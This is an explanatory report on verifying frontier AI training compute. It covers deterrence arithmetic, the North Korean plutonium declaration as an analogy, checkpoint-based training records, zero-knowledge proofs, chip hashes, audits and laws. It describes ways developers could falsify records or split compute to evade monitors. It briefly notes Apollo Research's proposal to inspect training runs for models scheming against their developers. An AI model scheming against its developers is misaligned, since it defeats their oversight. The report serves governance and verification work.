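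The usual reply is that withholding a model is expensive. A company trains a frontier model partly to sell access to it, and a withheld model loses value as rivals catch up.

It may also be enough to make cheating a bad bet. Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who will cheat only if they are likely to get away with it. Such a developer will decide against a hidden run if:

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from the run

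After an alarm, the monitor still has to confirm what happened before the developer is caught. If 30% of hidden runs trigger an alarm and investigators confirm half of those cases, the chance of getting caught is 15%. For a run worth $1 billion to the developer, the loss from getting caught would have to exceed about $6.7 billion to deter it. A developer that made five such runs would have a 56% chance of getting caught at least once, if the chances are independent.

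Withholding changes both sides of the calculation. In an invented case, $800 million of the $1 billion comes from selling the model and $200 million from using it internally. If the developer withholds the model, it gains only the $200 million, but its chance of getting caught drops to 2%, mostly because an employee might talk:

| Loss if caught | Expected result if it releases the model | Expected result if it withholds the model |
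|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $550 million gain | $140 million gain |
| $7 billion | $50 million loss | $60 million gain |
| $12 billion | $800 million loss | $40 million loss |

With a $7 billion loss, the release test doesn't stop the hidden run, but it keeps the developer from earning revenue by selling the model. The loss would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the run itself.

The commercial argument is weaker when most of a model's value comes from internal use. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could be worth more to its developer than any sales, and a government racing a rival may not care about sales at all. Companies may also be able to earn money from a model without releasing it. Mills describes an option some people see, in which companies keep their most capable models in-house and give outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. They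 could then collect some of the revenue while exposing much less of the model to outside testers.

False alarms also reduce deterrence. If the monitor penalized every developer that triggered an alarm, a cheating developer would face a 30% chance of the penalty and an honest one a 5% chance. Cheating would add only 25 percentage points to the risk, and honest developers would have good reason to oppose the scheme. But if the monitor dismissed every alarm that had a possible innocent explanation, a developer could prepare an explanation before cheating. Deterrence therefore depends on being able to investigate an alarm and on someone being willing to impose the penalty.

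### North Korea's plutonium declaration

Nuclear inspectors had strong evidence that a North Korean declaration was wrong, but could not finish investigating. In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first report on its nuclear material. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors then took samples at the plant where North Korea had done the work.

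*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains why the samples did not fit. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample can show how long ago the plutonium was purified. Residue in the cabinets where workers handled the purified metal pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The plutonium and the waste didn't match each other either. If both had come from the same fuel, they would have contained the different forms of plutonium in the same proportions, but the proportion of plutonium-240 differed. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were like "two gloves which don't match", and that there should be two more gloves somewhere (IAEA, 1993).

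#### What the mismatch established

The samples were strong evidence that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and that its declaration was incomplete. North Korea argued that old waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how evenly the reactor had irradiated its fuel. According to Albright, some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the cabinet readings.

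Blix said it could not be determined from the analysis whether the undeclared plutonium came to grams or kilograms. Inspectors thought North Korea might have processed extra fuel from a small research reactor, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or taken fuel from a larger reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms.

Estimates of the larger amount relied on other evidence. Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* says US intelligence believed that North Korea had secretly removed fuel during a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989. The State Department put the resulting plutonium at 6–8 kg, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency at 8–9 kg, and analysts in South Korea, Japan and Russia much higher. Albright gives 6–13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, but warns that such estimates may be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate North Korea's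 stock. A monitor estimating hidden AI training could be tempted to overestimate for the same reason.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases its finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to provide information and access. It does not accuse North Korea of diverting plutonium to weapons, but says the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Blix noted that errors in declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up, but months of questions had not done so in this case.

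#### A visit that found nothing

The case also shows how misleading the absence of an alarm can be. In September 1992 two IAEA officials visited a building near the plant and saw a single storey containing some military equipment and nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures that the agency received later showed a lower storey, which North Korea had hidden by piling earth around it. The building's construction strongly suggested that it was a store for nuclear waste. Albright points out that the visitors had brought no equipment that could detect a basement, so their visit should not have reassured anyone much.

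Other pictures showed workers covering what looked like a waste site with earth and planting trees on it. The agency asked to take samples at both places, and North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. The IAEA's board demanded access in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

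The inspectors lost another source of evidence in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the larger reactor. They had wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from known positions to check whether the original fuel was still there. North Korea unloaded the rods so quickly that the agency could no longer tell where each one had been. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods afterwards, but without the positions the measurements would have been meaningless.

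*The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) argues that the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as North Korea stopped separating more. Their October 1994 deal froze the program but postponed inspection of the two suspected waste sites for at least five years. Fischer also criticizes the Security Council for its reluctance to take the "appropriate measures" it had promised against violations. The inspectors had detected the problem, but North Korea faced much weaker consequences than a policy of deterrence would have required.

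IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) says the agency still could not verify that North Korea's declarations were correct and complete, and that its inspectors had not been in the country since April 2009. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. By April 2026 the head of the IAEA was citing an estimate of a few dozen warheads, according to Euronews (2026). This later arsenal doesn't show how much plutonium North Korea had in 1992, because the reactor that made the original plutonium was still operating decades later.

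#### Where the comparison fails

The inspectors could compare physical samples with each other using constant decay rates, whereas an AI monitor compares a developer's report with an estimate that depends on training efficiency, which changes every year. A model's weights may show which older model it came from, but they don't record how many operations its training took, when it was trained or on which chips.

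This greatly affects how far a mismatch should move the probability. Suppose an honest declaration would have produced samples like North Korea's only once in a thousand cases. With the same 5% prior and 30% detection rate as in the AI example, the mismatch would raise the probability of undeclared plutonium to 94%, compared with 24% for hidden training.

Separating plutonium also leaves waste that is hard to hide. Blix told the Security Council that separating one kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the 6–13 kg in Albright's estimate would have left 1,200–2,600 cubic metres. That waste can remain for decades. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) describes North Korea starting to uncover the buried site in March 2023, more than thirty years after covering it, with the tanks still there. A training run draws power and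 gives off heat while it lasts, but a year later the same chips may be serving customers, and nothing in the hardware would show what they did before.

An AI shortfall has the advantage of indicating how much training could be missing. In North Korea, the inspectors were almost certain from their samples that something was missing, but they couldn't tell whether it was a few grams or enough for a bomb. A monitor with a shortfall of 40 million GPU-hours knows roughly how much training it is looking for, but is much less sure that any of it took place.

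## Turning a suspicion into a finding

To find out whether the missing training took place, a monitor needs evidence from inside the developer. It can gather this evidence in five steps, starting with the least intrusive: ask the developer to reconcile the figures, request the released model's training record, test that record, compare it with facility logs and chip inventories, and seek interviews, whistleblower reports and inspections.

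The monitor and the developer should agree on these steps before any alarm occurs. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya drafts a verification system for rival states and points out that a mismatch could come from cheating, a fault in the monitor's software or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. The checks deter less if the monitor excuses every alarm or punishes every one, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure that end in a ruling of either technical error or malice.

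### Asking the developer to reconcile the figures

In the worked example, a developer reported 30 million GPU-hours for a model that seemed to need 70 million. The monitor should ask the developer which jobs produced the model, which earlier model it started from, how many tokens it processed and how many operations that took. The answer may resolve the suspicion immediately, for instance if the developer names an open-weight parent model that an ancestry test can confirm.

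Even a false answer is useful if it is specific. Suppose the developer replies that the model took 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what 30 million H100-hours yield at 40% utilization. The monitor can then check whether the training record agrees with that number. A general assurance about efficient methods gives the monitor nothing to test, and developers' public statements are often almost as hard to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims from 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from the information released with them.

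The developer may also refuse to answer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, compares this to refusing to cooperate with a financial audit, which is itself a sign of guilt. If the developer had agreed to answer such questions, the monitor can report the refusal as a violation without first proving that any hidden training took place, as the IAEA did with North Korea.

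### Testing the training record

The record that Shavit describes has three parts: the settings of the run, including the random seed that fixed the starting weights; the training data in the order the model processed it; and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. The settings and data almost completely determine the final weights. It should therefore be hard to invent a different history that ends in the same model, though nobody has proved this. The test has five stages:

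1. Before training, the developer gives the monitor a hash of the code, settings and data. The hash doesn't reveal the files, but any later change to them would produce a different one.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and commits to each of them in the same way.
3. Afterwards, the monitor confirms that the starting weights follow from the declared seed and that the last checkpoint matches the released model.
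4. The monitor picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It loads the earlier one, repeats the training on the listed data and checks that the result is close to the later one. An exact match is unlikely, because small differences in how chips round numbers build up.
5. The monitor adds up the operations in the whole record to get R.

Developers won't want to hand over their data and weights, so Shavit suggests repeating the training on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

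The monitor can save compute by repeating only parts of the run. Suppose the record of a run that took 70 million GPU-hours is divided into 10,000 segments. Repeating 30 of them takes about 210,000 GPU-hours. If the developer falsified a tenth of the segments and every falsified segment fails the test, the monitor has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Picking segments at random is much less likely to expose a record that leaves out an entire stage of training. The missing stage could fall entirely between two neighbouring checkpoints, and 30 random picks from 10,000 segments would have only a 0.3% chance of including that one. The monitor should therefore also measure how far the weights moved in every segment and repeat any with unusually large changes.

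This won't catch every false record. The method Shavit builds on, proof of learning, had its own rule for choosing segments, but later researchers devised false records that passed. A monitor can make forgery harder by keeping some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does, because the developer has to commit to a record before it knows what the monitor will check. The monitor can also require every run to start from a declared seed. Otherwise a developer could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended.

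*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that takes less compute, because the monitor only has to run each checkpoint on some samples, without repeating any training. A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen better than other data, so each checkpoint should do especially well on the data listed immediately before it in the record. In experiments on small language models, the paper's methods caught all the attacks then known against proof of learning.

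Reinforcement learning is harder to check. A developer can't commit to the data in advance because the model generates it during training, and Shavit found no obvious way around this. The developer could commit to each batch of attempts as the model produces it, but the monitor would then also have to check that the model actually produced it. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning can take more than half of a model's chip time.

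### What a verified record would settle

If a record passes the test, the monitor can replace its estimate of R with a count, which removes the largest source of error in the shortfall. If the count in the example is 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the 30 million reported hours were enough and the alarm was false.

If the count is 10^26 FLOP, whether the reported hours are plausible depends on the number format. Performing that many operations in the reported 30 million H100-hours would take 94% utilization in a 16-bit format, far above what developers achieve, but only 47% in an 8-bit format. The training code shows which format the developer used. If it was 16-bit, the monitor can be confident that the reported hours were too few.

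A record that fails the test shows that the developer's account is wrong, but not how much training the account leaves out. Corrupted files and poor record-keeping can also cause a failure, so the developer should have a chance to supply the missing material.

Even an accurate training record doesn't show where the training happened, because the same code and data give nearly the same weights on similar chips. Each record also covers only one model, and Shavit acknowledges that publishing records would not prove that a company hadn't trained others.

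### What works today

Nobody has shown that these tests work on a frontier training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, wrote in June 2026 that no technical method existed for checking a developer's claims about its training. They favour zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights or data. Earlier systems of this kind are far too small and slow:

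| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One use of a finished model | 81 million parameters | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One use of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds |

A frontier run can have millions of steps on a much larger model. At 250 seconds each, proving a million steps one after another would take about eight years. These systems also convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic first, so they don't prove what the chips calculated.

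Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer prove only a random selection of training steps. The developer would commit to its data, design and starting weights before training, and to intermediate results during it. A device on the network between the machines would record hashes of their traffic. Without this independent evidence, the developer could commit to a consistent record of a run that never took place.

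They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whereas an earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs was a 500,000-fold increase. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips give exactly repeatable results, which slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. The developer would also need about 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the latest 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model, which is modest for a large data center.

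The figures for a full-size model are projections, and the design still has 13 open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. Their first version would exclude mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centers, so it could not have checked DeepSeek-V3, which is a mixture of experts, or the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

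Cankaya aims for a system that inspectors could fit to existing data centers within weeks or months. Network devices would send hashes of the traffic to the monitor, and the developer would keep the traffic itself. The monitor could later choose random samples of the traffic for the developer to enter into a sealed computing environment. This environment would repeat the work and report only whether the work followed the rules. The target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The design is also untested, and Cankaya published it partly so that experts could point out mistakes.

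A regulator that can punish false statements may not need such strong technical guarantees. It could send auditors to examine checkpoints and job records on the developer's own machines. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes similar access, but to examine training runs for signs that a model is scheming against its developers. It distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk secrets by limiting how much data leaves its machines, but it has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements to protect short ones. Apollo Research suggests developing the methods on older runs first, because their secrets have lost some of their value.

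### Comparing the record with chips and logs

After verifying the record, the monitor must still find out where the run took place. Suppose the record lists the 30 million hours as work done by about 14,000 H100s at one site over 90 days. The site's inventory for those dates should list at least that many chips, and its job logs, electricity use and network traffic should all show a run of that length. If the site had only 6,000 chips at the time, the developer must have done some of the work elsewhere.

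Agreement is weaker evidence because the chips may have been training something else. Sensors such as Kimpson's current probe could confirm that the chips were doing the declared kind of work, but not which model they were training.

Shavit proposes connecting the model to the hardware by changing the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them. At random moments, each chip would pause, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. An inspector could later read the hashes and ask the developer for the training records that explain them. A hash that matches no record would show that the chip did undeclared work.

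The same hashes could show that a released model was trained on chips other than the developer's known ones. If each chip logged one hash every ten days, the rate Shavit uses, 10,000 chips training for 90 days would leave about 90,000 hashes. If inspectors checked a large sample of the developer's known chips and found none of these hashes, the model would be very unlikely to have been trained on those chips.

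Inspectors could find a large undeclared run by checking relatively few chips. For a developer with 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit calculates that checking 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month of its end. This applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because the copies from the first half don't yet show a violation. To find a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million newer chips, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. Shavit estimates that this would take 232 people, fewer than the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021.

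Many older chips lack the security features this system requires, and the inspections would miss any site that isn't on the monitor's list.

If the developer rents its chips, the monitor should compare the record with the cloud providers' logs too. A developer could split one large job among several accounts or providers so that no single part attracts attention. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" and conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect it. The monitor would need to combine the providers' logs, because each provider sees only the jobs on its own chips.

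### Interviews, whistleblowers and inspections

Some of the people who ran the job will know about an undeclared site even if documents don't reveal it. The monitor can interview engineers separately about which cluster they used, who fixed it when it failed and how they moved the finished weights, then compare their answers with the record. If several people independently name the same undeclared site, the monitor knows where to inspect. The monitor learns much less if nobody names one, since only a few employees may have known.

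A whistleblower's report is most useful when it includes something the monitor can check, such as an address, an invoice or the hash of a checkpoint. An anonymous claim that a company "has another cluster" might justify more questions but doesn't establish a violation.

An inspection can provide the most direct proof. Inspectors at a suspected site could compare the chips' serial numbers with the inventory and look for stored checkpoints. Unlisted chips would confirm that the developer had unmonitored compute, although the developer might have used them for something other than training. Checkpoints from the middle of the released model's training run would be strong evidence that the developer trained it there. An empty building would do little to rule out training at the site, because the developer could have moved the chips.

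### Requiring every release to match a declared run

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary under a stricter rule that let developers release only models matching a training run they had already declared. Two of the example rules in Cankaya's draft would provide the basis for this. Together, they would require developers to report their models during and after training, commit to every checkpoint with an independent body, and deploy only models on an approved list.

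An unmatched release would break the rule whether the model took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. The monitor wouldn't have to estimate R, so algorithmic progress couldn't cause a false alarm. The main risk would be clerical error. For instance, developers often compress a model before serving it, which changes its weights and therefore its hash, so they would have to register each compressed version too.

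Anyone can check an open-weight model by hashing the published files. A closed model is harder to check because the developer could register one model and serve another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a type of cryptographic proof that could prevent this. The provider commits to a model and proves that each response came from it. Anthropic mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. The proof would show which model gave an answer, but not how the developer trained that model.

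The rule would be even simpler during a complete pause on training, because no new model could have come from a permitted training run. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in systems that check only whether monitored chips are running permitted models. Checking training as well is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui warns against relying entirely on inference-only checks.

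Matching releases to runs would still miss several kinds of hidden training:

- **Unreleased models.** Cankaya's approved list also covers models that a company uses only internally, but the monitor would have to be able to see that use.
- **Understated runs.** A developer could declare a real run and leave out part of it. The release would match, and the monitor would find the omission only by testing the training record.
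- **Hidden helpers.** A registered model could learn from the outputs of a secret one.

Cankaya objects more broadly to relying on totals, arguing that even accurate figures for a model's training compute, or for the split between training and serving, would reveal too little to stop covert development. The draft therefore calls for evidence that identifies each workload. That standard makes sense for a treaty between hostile states. A national regulator could begin with less, because it can question staff and demand documents when the totals look wrong.

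### What developers should report

Dean and Larsen's proposed log has a column for the model, but they leave it blank for research and development jobs. An auditor could therefore look up which chips served a model, but would have to use the code and datasets to work out which chips trained it. Naming the resulting model in each training entry would be a small change that would let the monitor count only the relevant jobs in M.

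Together with five other fields, it would remove many of the ambiguities in the comparison:

| Field | What the developer would enter | What the monitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | A hash of the weights that the job produced | Count only the jobs behind a particular release |
| Parent model | The hash and owner of any model the run started from | Subtract inherited training from R |
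| Time window | When each job started and stopped | Check that the reports cover the whole run and that the site had enough chips at the time |
| Chip type | The chip model and the number format | Convert hours to FLOP without a twofold error |
| External compute | Hours on rented or partner-owned chips, and the provider's name | Compare the entry with the provider's bill |
| Data sources | Where each dataset came from, including any model that wrote it | Look for distillation and count the compute spent on generating data |

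Dean and Larsen's log already includes the time window and chip type, but not the number format. They warn that a company can end up using external compute without intending to deceive anyone, and recommend that each company state explicitly that it has no external compute outside the report.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, while allowing reasonable approximations. This would make it harder to hide work by calling it an experiment, but the total would be larger than the narrow R that the subtraction uses. Developers should therefore report both the project's total compute and the compute used in the final run.

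### How accurate an audit could be

Dean and Larsen estimate that a robust audit could limit the error to about 6%, but this figure is for a proposed system and doesn't come from a real audit. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". Lifland rates confidence in the broader case for these disclosures as medium.

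A 6% error also amounts to more GPU-hours for a larger developer. Over 180 days, a company with 200,000 H100-equivalents has 864 million GPU-hours, and 6% of that is about 52 million, more than the 40-million-hour shortfall in the example. For a company with 20,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is about 5 million hours, so the same audit could rule out a 40-million-hour shortfall in its known facilities.

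A trial would provide better evidence than an estimate. A company could let a small internal team disguise a training run of known size and see whether the auditors found it. Repeating this with different teams would measure the monitor's detection rate.

### Legal powers to demand the evidence

Of the three main schemes, the European Union's gives regulators the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document each model's design, data sources, training time and compute. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings further duties such as safety testing. The European Commission can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself and request access to the source code. It can fine a company that supplies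 false or incomplete information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers would cover the first two steps of an investigation and part of the third. But the developer still supplies the initial compute figure, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out. The required documents also describe individual models, not all the chips a developer can use, and the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market.

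California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report serious incidents. The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't require a company to disclose how it divides its compute.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies add compute disclosures to these frameworks, which would make it riskier to publish false figures. But the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, while renting the 40 million missing hours would cost about $78 million. They therefore want to move the disclosures somewhere with greater liability, such as financial reports. They expect this would also lead chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully.

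SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data-center technician who knew about an undeclared cluster might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and gives a monitor no legal power to make a developer hand over a training record. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The auditors could check compute reports if the companies asked them to and gave them access to the logs.
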